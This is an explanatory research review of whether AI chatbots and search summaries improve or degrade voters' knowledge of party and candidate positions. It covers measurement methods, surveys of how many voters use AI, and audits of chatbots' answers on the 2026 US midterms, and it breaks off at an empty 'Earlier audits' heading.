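# Does AI Search Improve or Degrade Voters' Knowledge of Party Positions? The Evidence and How to Measure It

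## What counts as knowing a party's position, and what AI search changes

AI search means getting information as a written answer from a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text. The answer can come from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, or appear above the ordinary results of a search engine, as Google's AI Overviews do. Some voters use AI search before elections to find out what the parties stand for. Researchers have surveyed these users, run experiments on them and graded the answers they get, to find out whether AI search makes voters better or worse informed. Few of these studies have measured whether voters can correctly say where a party stands.

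Knowing parties' positions matters most where many parties compete. A voter who wants higher taxes on wealth can deliberately vote for them only if she knows which parties propose them. A party's reputation as left or right gives her a hint, but only a weak one for centrist parties, which often take vague or inconsistent positions.

### The official record

A party position is what a party officially says it would do on an issue. Two places to find it are the party's manifesto and its own answers to the questionnaire behind a voting advice application (VAA), an online tool that compares a voter's opinions with the parties'. According to the Düsseldorf research institute DIID, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat asks users to agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 statements, then calculates how close they are to each party. The parties respond to the same statements, usually with a short reason, so researchers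 can check AI systems' answers against the parties' own.

The answer key has gaps. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with material from the Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer. It uses only 17 of the 38 statements for BSW, a new German party, because the other entries gave no reason for the party's position.

Political scientists don't agree that a party's own statements should define its position. *Knowing more from less* (Kritzinger, Giebler and Banducci, 2017) lists the competing standards: the average voter's impression, expert judgement, surveys of candidates, and manifestos. Van der Brug compared Dutch voters' impressions with how the parties had voted in parliament. The choice of standard can change which voters count as right. If a party's manifesto promises to protect pensions and the party then votes to cut them, a voter who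 remembers the vote will be marked wrong on a test based on the manifesto. For research on AI search, the official statement is still the most practical standard because it is public and dated.

### How researchers test voters

The most direct method is to have people match statements to parties. Matthieu, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Voting Advice Application Use Increases Party Position Knowledge*, asked Belgians aged 16 to 30 whether each of seven Flemish parties agreed or disagreed with six policy statements, with "don't know" as a third option. They checked each person's 42 answers against positions supplied by the party leaders.

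The results for people who had not used a VAA show that an average can hide large differences in knowledge. On a statement that the EU should help more people migrate to Europe safely, 85% correctly gave the position of Vlaams Belang, a radical right party. Only 8% got the socialist party Vooruit right, and 64% got it wrong, probably because they inferred its answer from its place on the left. On legalising cannabis, more than half chose "don't know" for many of the parties. The final score gives 0 to both wrong answers and "don't know", so it would not change if an AI answer turned a voter's "don't know" into a mistake. Schultze (2014), who studied Wahl-O-Mat users in the 2009 German election, measured correct knowledge and misinformation separately, and work on AI search needs to do the same.

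Other studies ask people to place parties on a scale. Kritzinger and her co-authors used a survey from the 2009 European Parliament elections in which respondents placed each party on an eleven-point scale for or against European integration. They call the distance between that placement and the party's verified position the "perception gap". The average gap was more than one point even for the best-understood party and almost five for some others. A scale can give partial credit for an answer close to the correct one, which an agree-or-disagree item cannot. But it doesn't measure knowledge of particular policies, and the researchers had to flag respondents who gave every party the same position. Jacobs had young Belgians place a fictional party on the left-right axis. That tests whether they understand the axis, but a person could pass without knowing where any real party stands.

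The third common instrument is the multiple-choice quiz. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher asked Californians about measures on their 2024 ballot, using questions answered in the state's official voter guide. The format would suit party positions equally well.

### Four things that studies measure instead

Much of the evidence about AI and elections concerns knowledge of things other than party positions. Some of it is about voting procedure, such as registration deadlines, identity documents and polling hours. A chatbot that gets these wrong can keep someone from voting, but a person can know the procedure without knowing any party's policies.

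Another substitute is belief in true and false claims about policy issues. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had participants rate their agreement with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, before and after researching some of these topics. This measures truth discernment, meaning how much more a person believes the true claims than the false ones. Someone may learn the real crime figures and still not know which party wants longer sentences. The result applies to party positions only to the extent that AI systems are about as reliable on them as on policy facts, and party positions, unlike climate science, change with each manifesto.

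A third group of studies examines the match between voters and parties. Westle and colleagues note that the Wahl-O-Mat is meant both to inform people about positions and to foster "correct voting", which means voting for the party that best fits one's interests and ideas. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues tested whether British voters knew how close they were to each party. This is closer to knowledge of positions, but a voter can learn from a VAA that her match with the Greens is 80% without being able to name one Green policy. A voter can also choose a well-matched party out of habit, without knowing its positions.

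Feeling informed is the weakest proxy for knowing a party's position. Kamoen and Liebrecht, who added a chatbot to a VAA, reported higher *perceived* political knowledge among its users. But perceived knowledge can differ from actual knowledge. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) had 85 people learn with several versions of an AI tool, and the standard chatbot produced high perceived understanding and the lowest measured learning. Those were study tasks, so the gap may be larger or smaller for politics, but the result is reason enough not to treat users' satisfaction as evidence of learning.

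### Confident error, and answers with or without the tool

A voter who does not know a party's position is uninformed, while one who is sure of the wrong position is misinformed. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) drew this distinction in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, using a telephone survey in Illinois in which about 300 people took a quiz on welfare. Of those who gave an answer, 90% misjudged welfare's share of the federal budget, and on most of the questions the errors leaned in an anti-welfare direction. This matters because random guesses largely cancel out across an electorate, while a mistake that many people share can move collective opinion, and people who firmly believe it resist correction. AI search could produce shared errors because one system may give thousands of voters the same wrong answer.

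Firmly held false beliefs are harder to detect than Kuklinski and his co-authors assumed. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked people the same questions twice. People who first said they were 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it a probability of only about 0.75 the second time, compared with about 0.95 for people who had been certain of a right one. Graham concluded that most "certain" errors are guesses based on mistaken reasoning. So a single survey taken just after a person reads a false AI answer cannot show whether they firmly believe it. A good test would offer a "don't know" option, ask how sure the person is, and repeat the questions later.

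The results of a later test also depend on whether people still have the tool. An aided test, which lets people consult the chatbot or website while they answer, measures what they can find out, while an unaided test measures what they have retained. In the *BallotBot* experiment, people with a chatbot did much better on the harder questions than people with the official guide. A week later, without either source, the two groups scored the same. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) reports a similar fade in an educational setting, where students who had used ChatGPT or Google did no better than an e-textbook group after three weeks.

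The right test depends on whether a voter can look up answers while voting. The aided score is the relevant one for someone who fills in a postal ballot at home and can ask again, while the unaided score matters more for someone who reads an answer on Tuesday and votes on Sunday. YouGov found that some respondents to online surveys look up the answers, so a test that appears unaided may not be.

### How an AI system produces an answer about a party

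A chatbot without web access answers from its training alone. Training adjusts the model's numerical settings until it predicts text well, and those settings hold all it retains about a party. If a voter asks about the party's position on rent control, the model cannot look it up in the manifesto. It generates a likely answer from the traces of old manifestos, news reports, opponents' attacks and the party's general reputation. Training also stops on a fixed date, so if the party has since changed its policy, the voter gets the old one, written just as fluently.

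Web search adds several steps, and each of them can fail:

1. The system either starts a search or answers from training. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a test of five commercial models with their makers' own search tools, concluded that this partly depends on how the user words the question. A voter who asks about a party's view on nuclear power without mentioning the coming election may therefore get old information.
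2. The system turns the question into search terms and fetches pages. The top page may be a rival's campaign site or a news story about the previous manifesto.
3. The model writes an answer from the passages it has received, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Here a condition can drop out, so that "cut the tax once the budget balances" becomes "cut the tax".

Peters and colleagues tested the third step on its own by giving three models prepared passages on German and Dutch parties. When the evidence was clear, the models scored close to the maximum. When the researchers removed the relevant passage, GPT-5.4 declined to answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually noted the gap but then often answered from training. Most of those answers matched the party's real stance (93% for Claude, 79% for Qwen), probably because the models' training had ended close to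 the elections. Answers from training would be less reliable for a later election. When two passages conflicted, GPT and Qwen often adopted the one that came first in the German test, but not in the Dutch one. Other language models scored the answers without human checks, so small differences between the three models deserve little weight.

An AI Overview reaches people who never set out to consult an AI. When a voter searches Google, it may show a short text above the links, in which a model condenses material from the web. The faults of web search apply here too, with less space to cover the parties' positions. Suppose five parties want to lower the voting age and the overview lists three. Checking each sentence for accuracy would find no error, but a reader who stops there may come away wrong about the other two parties.

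### One hundred voters

In an invented example, 40 of 100 voters know a party's position on an issue, 45 don't know it, and 15 have it wrong. All of them ask an AI that is right 85% of the time, and all believe its answer. In a second version, the same AI answers 100 better-informed voters, 90 of whom already had the position right.

| Invented example | Right | Don't know | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
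| Ordinary voters, before | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Ordinary voters, after | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Well-informed voters, before | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| Well-informed voters, after | 85 | 0 | 15 |

Among the ordinary voters, 45 more people end up right. The number who are wrong stays at 15, but they are mostly different people. If the AI's errors are spread evenly, 6 of the 40 who knew the position now have it wrong, and about 13 of the 15 who had it wrong now have it right. Among the well-informed voters, the same AI leaves 5 fewer people right and five times as many wrong. An accuracy figure alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a system informs or misinforms voters, because that also depends on who uses it. People who look up party policies may well know more than average to begin with.

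The example simplifies in two ways. Real users do not believe everything the system tells them, and those most confident in a wrong belief may be the least willing to give it up. Also, if the system gave everyone the same answer, all 100 would be right or all 100 would be wrong about any given position, so the figure of 85 makes sense only as an average over many positions.

The net effect of AI search is the difference between what voters know with it available and what they would have known without it, which even a correct before-and-after count can miss. If the 100 ordinary voters would have used web search instead, and 80 of them would have ended up right, AI search has produced a net gain of 5 correct voters, not 45. If 90 would have ended up right with web search, AI search has left 5 fewer voters right. For voters who would have looked up nothing, it is fair to compare what they knew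 before and after.

Experiments outside politics have produced conflicting results on how AI compares with web search. *Search or Chat?* (2026) cites work by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), learners were more accurate after using a language model than after searching, and the researchers attributed the difference to their set-up and criteria. Luettgau and his co-authors compared their chatbots with web search without AI, but noted that most search engines now show their own AI summaries. A voter who avoids chatbots and uses Google may therefore still be using AI search.

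## Surveys of how many voters ask AI about politics

How much AI search can change an electorate's knowledge depends partly on how many voters use it. Surveys can estimate that share, but they don't measure what users learned, and the estimates vary a lot with the wording of the question. One British survey from 2024 produced two quite different figures.

### Two figures from one survey

In the four days after the UK general election of 4 July 2024, Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters. They asked everyone which sources they had used over the past four weeks to find out about British politics or current affairs. Television was the most common source, at 54%. Social media was at 36%, internet search at 29% and chatbots at 9%.

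Another question, which covered only chatbots, had people tick the topics they had asked a chatbot about in the same four weeks, from a list that included health, cooking and legal advice. Among chatbot users, 32% ticked UK current affairs or political issues. The researchers convert this into 13% of all eligible voters, which implies that about two in five eligible voters used chatbots.

The researchers don't explain why 13% had asked a chatbot about politics when only 9% had used one to find out about politics, but the questionnaire suggests a reason. Someone who watched the BBC for a month and asked ChatGPT one thing about inflation may not think of ChatGPT as one of her sources. She is more likely to remember asking it if the question mentions chatbots and then the topic. On that reading, 9% is roughly the share of voters who thought of AI as a source, and 13% is the share who remembered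 asking it anything political.

The question behind the 13% figure covered all current affairs, so a query about the war in Ukraine would count. The institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, nevertheless describes these voters as seeking information "directly relevant to their electoral choice", and Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, a chapter on the 2026 Scottish election, repeats the figure in similar terms. A follow-up question listed topics such as the economy, immigration and the health service, but had no option for what the parties were proposing. The share of voters who asked a chatbot about a party's position is therefore unknown, and presumably below 13%.

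Among those who had used chatbots for politics, 89% found the answers useful, 87% thought them accurate and 62% thought them politically neutral. These percentages seem to leave out people who answered "don't know". The accuracy rating is weak evidence that the answers were right, because people who ask about a party's policy usually don't know it and so can't easily spot a wrong answer. Americans asked in 2026 were warier. In Haner (2026), *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

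### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later polls give figures for three countries. In the Netherlands, de León, Votta and colleagues asked 1,220 people about their plans shortly before the October 2025 election. In the United States, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a similar poll of 1,892 registered voters by Change Research, and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers 1,000 adults. The newest American estimate is from Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. For the elections held across Britain in May 2026, Lepper (2026) reported a poll of more than 2,000 voters by the think tank Demos, and the University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI* describes a Scottish study.

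| Survey | Whom it covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| de León and colleagues, 2025 | Dutch citizens | Likely to ask AI for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | US adults | Ever using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | up to 44% |
| Caucus AI, May 2026 | US registered voters | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
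| Lepper, on the Demos poll, 2026 | UK voters | Used an AI service to find out about the May elections | 20% |
| University of Strathclyde, May 2026 | Scottish voters | Used AI to research party policies, candidates or leaders, or to check claims | about 10% |
| Van Green, October 2026 | US adults | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |

The two highest figures come from the broadest questions. Verasight's figure includes anyone who didn't answer "never", so it would count someone who asked AI one question about politics in a year. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, Demos asked about any "AI chatbot or AI search service", so its figure could include people who had only read an AI Overview. The Dutch and Change Research figures measure intentions, and people don't always follow through. Only the Strathclyde question mentions party policies, and it groups them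 with leaders and fact-checking.

The Pew survey is the most relevant to party positions because it also asked what people wanted to know. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the detailed results, 76% of the adults who used chatbots for election information had looked for candidates' positions on issues, 71% had checked things they had heard, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to choose a candidate. So about 6% of American adults had asked a chatbot where a candidate stood. This small share limits the effect on average knowledge. If those 6% each scored ten points higher on a test of positions than they would have otherwise, the average for all adults would rise by 0.6 points.

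Pew finished interviewing 16 days before the midterm elections of 3 November, so it missed anyone who first turned to a chatbot in the last two weeks. The final figure could well be higher than 8%, since undecided people often do their research late. No pollster seems to have published a post-election survey on the question yet.

Use is growing from a low base. Pew Research Center's June report on Americans and AI (2026) found that 13% of adults used chatbots to get news in February. According to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), the same report found that 49% had ever used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Haner's August survey found that 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. In Britain, a later survey that Spill describes asked a new sample the 2024 question about sources, and its results suggest that the share naming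 chatbots has more than doubled from 9%.

### Who asks, and what else they read

Younger adults are generally more likely to ask AI about politics. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults were using chatbots for election information, a gap broadly similar to that in chatbot use generally. Among the Dutch, 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. In Scotland, use did not fall steadily with age. There, 25% of people aged 25 to 34 had used generative AI often or very often for information about the election, but only 16% of those aged 16 to 24 had.

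In the Change Research poll, voters of colour were more likely than white voters to plan on using a chatbot (21% against 12%), and men were slightly more likely than women. Voters undecided about which party to back for Congress were less likely to plan on it (9%) than those who had chosen the Democrats (15%) or the Republicans (17%). They were also less likely to use each of the other sources in the poll. Undecided voters may have the most to learn, but none of these surveys tested that, so it remains unclear whether AI reaches less informed people or mainly those who already follow politics.

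The net effect also depends on whether people use AI alongside their other sources or instead of them. Survey answers suggest they use it alongside them. Only 1% of the adults in Haner's survey named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news, and 65% never used them for it. For *Action, Ease & Personalization* (2026), Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues at the research centre CNTI interviewed 53 people in the United States and India who used a chatbot at least weekly, and watched them use it on a shared screen. In these interviews, held in October 2025, nobody relied on chatbots alone to know what was happening. People switched between chatbots, news sites and search engines, and often asked a chatbot for background that a news story had left out, such as who a public figure was.

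As the researchers point out, the interviews can't show how common any of this is. They also recruited only people who followed the news at least somewhat closely, who were likely to have other sources. Someone who hardly reads the news and asks a chatbot the day before an election would not have qualified.

The word "supplement" can also mislead because someone can keep all her news habits and still replace one source with another on a particular question. If she still watches the evening news but asks ChatGPT about the Greens' housing policy, where last year she would have opened the party's website, AI has replaced the source that would have told her the policy. A survey about general habits would record AI as a supplement. To measure replacement properly, a survey would have to ask what she would otherwise have done to answer that question, and few people can say reliably.

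An AI answer can also replace the sources it links to. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people treated links as a sign that an answer was accurate and rarely clicked on them. They checked an answer mainly when it contradicted their expectations or the stakes were high. A voter who expects a left-wing party to support a wealth tax, and reads that it does, would therefore have little reason to check, even if the party had dropped the policy.

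### AI answers that nobody requested

Many more people see AI answers in ordinary search results than use a chatbot. In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of American adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who said they see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy notes that people may just be noticing them more. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google to learn about candidates, four times as many as expected to use a chatbot.

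For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) automatically ran 55,393 trending American search queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government, but 26.6% for health, another sensitive subject. Google says that it holds overviews back on sensitive topics, but it doesn't publish its criteria.

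The form of the query made a larger difference. Queries that began with a question word such as "how" or "who" produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all others. A voter who types "Greens rent control" is therefore less likely to get an AI answer than one who types "what do the Greens want to do about rent". These rates cover all topics, so the rate for political questions is probably lower than 64.7%.

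If each search independently had a 7.5% chance of showing an AI overview, a voter who made ten political searches during a campaign would have a 54% chance of seeing at least one. The true figure for voters could be higher or lower, since over half of the trending queries were about sport and only 2,166 were about politics. The program also used a fresh browser with no history for each search. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that in February 2026, testers from the States United Democracy Center saw Google switch to showing only links for election queries in the browser's incognito mode. A fresh browser resembles that mode, so Xu and colleagues may have seen fewer political overviews than a logged-in user would.

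The same study checked whether the pages cited by the overviews supported what the overviews said. A language model split the texts into 98,020 single claims and compared each one with the full text of the cited pages. It found no adequate support for 11.0% of them. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98. The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the program couldn't read social media posts or videos that some overviews cite. If those posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

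Political overviews did better than most, with 93.65% of their claims supported, though there were only 162 of these overviews. This is only partly reassuring about knowledge of party positions, because a claim that accurately repeats a news story counts as supported even if the story misreported the manifesto. Checking claims one by one also can't reveal that an overview left out a party.

AI overviews cited more credible websites than the first page of ordinary results as a whole, on a scale that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. But the first three links scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources (0.753 against 0.736). Someone who would otherwise have opened one of those links gains nothing in source quality from the overview, and may never open a link. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) found that people who saw a summary in searches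 from March 2025 clicked through to other websites less often.

### Errors in what people report

The most obvious weakness of these surveys is their vague questions, because "politics" and "information" mean different things to different people. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified what people wrote to AI systems on political matters and found that 89.5% of it was information seeking, writing or processing documents, much of it for dealing with public institutions. Someone who had a chatbot explain a benefits form might truthfully say she had used AI for a political matter.

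Memory errors can lead people to underreport or overreport their AI use. Few people could list what they asked a chatbot three weeks ago, and a question that lists possible topics may lead them to claim more than they did. Those who only read an AI summary above the search results would probably tick "internet search" and not be counted as AI users. In Eddy's survey, 9% weren't sure how often they saw such summaries. De León and colleagues suspect that some people also hide their use because they expect disapproval, so the real Dutch figure may exceed 10%.

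Online surveys may also overstate AI use, if the people who answer them use AI more than others do. Luettgau and colleagues' raw sample had too many full-time workers and too many people aged 25 to 34 (19% of the sample, compared with 14% of the population). They weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social grade. This can't correct the estimate if 60-year-olds who join online panels are more comfortable with chatbots than other 60-year-olds. Change Research's sample may have the same problem, because it recruited people through online advertisements and text messages.

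Some respondents may be fake. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists them among the new threats to polling. They distort small percentages most. If 4% of a sample click at random and half of them say yes, a true rate of 6% comes out as almost 8%, nearly a third too high.

Pew tries to avoid these problems by choosing its panel members at random from the population, and it interviewed 236 of them by telephone in October. Its margin of error for the 8% figure was 1.5 percentage points. But after refusals and dropouts, only 3% of the people it originally tried to reach took the survey, and they may differ from the rest in ways that weighting doesn't correct. Pew's figure is the lowest in the table, possibly in part because its sampling was more careful and its question covered only chatbots and the 2026 elections.

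## Audits of chatbots' answers about voting and candidates

Researchers audit AI's answers about elections by putting set questions to a chatbot or an AI Overview and grading the answers for accuracy, usually against official records. Several American groups did so before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They asked mostly about voting procedure, such as registration and postal ballots, and about who was standing. Only one clearly asked about candidates' policies, and its announcement gives no separate error rate for those questions.

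The headline results range from no factual errors to a 90% failure rate. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers designed their audits.

### How an audit is built

Audits choose their questions in different ways. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, on the 2024 British election, used 100 questions with verifiable answers, drawn from fact-checkers, news guides and official bodies. Democracy Reporting International asked four chatbots ten questions in each of ten EU languages, worded simply, as an average user would. For the largest 2026 audit, described in Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the Dewey Square Group copied the searches that Google suggests as people type. Those suggestions reflect what people look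 up, though people may word their questions to a chatbot differently.

Chatbots' answers about voting depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, gives an example from Utah, where postal ballots have a field for a four-digit identification number. A voter who leaves it blank doesn't lose her vote, because officials can check her signature instead. When asked directly about this rule, chatbots mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about postal voting, they mentioned the digits in only 9 of 36 answers, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. An audit that asked only narrow questions would therefore overstate how well chatbots inform voters, since a voter who doesn't know a rule exists can't ask about it.

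The auditor then decides whether to question the chatbot through the app that voters use or through the programming interface (API), which lets software send questions straight to the model. An API makes it easy to collect thousands of answers. But the app may include hidden instructions, election safeguards or a banner with an official link that the API lacks. De la Fuente and colleagues used an API for five of their six models and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand.

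Auditors also have to choose the location and language of their questions. American election rules differ by state, so the same researchers made each question appear to come from the state it concerned. They asked every question in both English and Spanish.

Auditors also have to choose how often to ask each question, because a chatbot can answer differently each time and a single answer may be unusually accurate or inaccurate. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023) repeatedly questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat before elections and found that the probability of a wrong answer stayed constant, even as more information became available.

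The auditor also needs a grading rule and someone to apply it. For the procedural questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a language model first compared each answer with a reference text the researchers had written from official sources, and seven analysts then assigned the grade.

### The audits of the 2026 midterms

*AI and Elections*, a report by States United, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews twice. In September and October 2025, States United collected 497 answers in six states to three basic questions about how to register and when the primary and general elections were. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 answers in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania to a wider set of questions, including who was running for governor. Between the rounds, the share of answers with a verifiable factual error fell from 6.9% to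 zero for Google and from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT.

The fall is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the questions and states changed too. Google also switched to bare lists of links partway through the second round. At least 79 of the 402 answers took this form, which has only nine words of standard text and so almost no room for a factual error.

ChatGPT did much worse on completeness in the same audit. It left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about governors' races, 35.7% of those about attorneys general and 28.6% of those about secretaries of state. The samples were small; the figure for governors is consistent with 16 incomplete answers out of 18. In Arizona, where at least nine candidates had declared and filing was still open, every written answer about the governor's race was incomplete, compared with 44.4% in Pennsylvania. The rate would probably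 be lower in October, once the ballot was settled. Even so, Thania Sanchez of States United told CyberScoop that the answers tended to name the Republican and the Democrat and omit third-party candidates, which could leave a voter thinking that only two people were running.

States United considers a referral to the state's official election website the most important thing an answer can offer. ChatGPT mentioned such a site in 39.4% of its answers. The rate was 88.2% for answers about the nearest polling place, which a chatbot can't work out without an address, and 33.6% for the others. Google's written summaries mentioned one in 55.6% of cases, and its bare lists of links in none. That last figure is misleading, because by the researchers' count the lists contained an average of 1.6 to 1.9 links to state government sites, though no text recommending them.

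The audit by de la Fuente and colleagues covers more models and more difficult cases. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions, built on false or disputed claims, for each of ten states. Asking in both languages produced 2,400 answers. They picked the states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results describe harder cases than the average state.

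In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were plainly wrong. The researchers conclude that 12% could seriously mislead a voter. That figure seems too low, because they define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a voter having a ballot rejected, missing a deadline or being turned away.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English once, so chance alone could explain the gap between the top two or any gap among the other four. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 18-point gap between Gemini and Grok.

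Every model did worse in Spanish, and the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55%. About two thirds of that drop came from answers that got the basics right but left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline or exception. The models dealt much better with false claims, refuting them in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Those claims had attracted many published fact-checks, so a new or local rumour might be harder to refute.

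Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report on seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews. By late October, the Dewey Square Group had collected 151,872 answers about 63 competitive races. In October, the graders found wrong or out-of-date facts in 13.9% of a sample of answers about voting logistics. In 5.9% of the sample, the mistake could, for example, send a voter to the polls on the wrong day. Across all questions, including those about candidates' backgrounds and policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, or 10.9% if misleading claims are included.

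Results varied more between products than between questions. Roughly a third of Claude's answers to voting questions, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or out of date. When asked in Spanish, 32% of the voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% when asked in English.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), published in the Washington Post, examined more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had written for addresses across the country. It found that 48% of the guides didn't say which congressional district the address was in. Of the guides that named a district, 22% named the wrong one, so about 11% of all the guides put a voter in the wrong district. The 48% became the most widely repeated figure of the campaign. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins,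 2026) presented it under the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate", although those guides had left the district out rather than named the wrong one.

ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, mainly because they named no district. An audit that counts only false statements gives a chatbot a better score for leaving things out. The guides also contained statements that were false wherever the voter lived. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026, and Claude presented two candidates for state office in Wyoming as rivals for the US Senate.

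### Which sources the answers cite

Several audits also recorded the links in each answer. For ordinary questions about procedure, de la Fuente and colleagues found that 60% of citations went to government sites and about 25% to civic nonprofits, and that no model tended to cite partisan sources. The mix of sources had little to do with accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did best, though government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Whether an answer cited anything mattered much more. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had answered from its training without searching.

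Chatbots cite different kinds of sources when asked about candidates. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia an average of more than five times per answer. In the Dewey data, local and regional news supplied 17% of all citations, national news 10.8% and social media 6%. When the questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. The researchers asked no matching questions about attacks on Republicans, so we can't tell from the data whether partisan sources appear more for one side.

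Campaign websites, the obvious place to find candidates' official positions, made up only 4.6% of citations. If chatbots mostly cite news reports about those positions instead, their answers will have the same errors and omissions as the reports.

Wrong information can also look well supported. On 20 October the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that 869 answers in the Dewey data, about 0.6% of the total, quoted Wedgewood's numbers. These answers covered 15 of the 63 races. None cited Wedgewood's own site. The chatbots had taken the numbers from websites that collect polls, so a voter who checked the link would have found the fake poll listed beside real ones. Similarly, Schaul and Duncan found that ChatGPT had taken a wrong congressional district in Georgia from a small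 site whose content was largely AI-generated. A false account of a party's policy could spread in the same way.

### One question under several grading rules

Suppose nine candidates are running for governor in Arizona, and a voter asks three chatbots, "Who is running for governor in Arizona, and when is the primary?" Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July in early 2026, and Muse Spark gave the old date in June. The first chatbot lists all nine candidates but also gives the old date. The second gives the right date but lists only eight candidates. The third gets both right but links only to Wikipedia instead of the state's election site. The table shows how the published rules would probably treat each answer.

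| Fault in the answer | States United | De la Fuente and colleagues | Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old date | Inaccurate | Outdated | Outdated, could mislead |
| Missing candidate | Accurate but incomplete | Incomplete | No error on a stated fact |
| Missing link | Accurate, but no referral to the state site | Accurate and complete | No error |

An audit that counts omissions and missing official links as failures can have a much higher failure rate than one that counts only false statements. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the firm Forum AI found that four chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", though only about 36% contained a factual error.

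The right rule depends on the harm in question. The old date is the most dangerous of the three faults for someone who wants to vote, because she would turn up two weeks late. The missing candidate is worse for someone trying to learn what the candidates stand for, because she can't compare that candidate's policies with the others'. The missing link does harm only if the answer is wrong or the voter wants to know more.

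The reference answers also go out of date. "4 August" was correct until the state moved the primary, so an auditor who didn't update the reference would mark the new date as an error. Audits of party positions have the same problem whenever a party replaces its manifesto.

### Earlier audits

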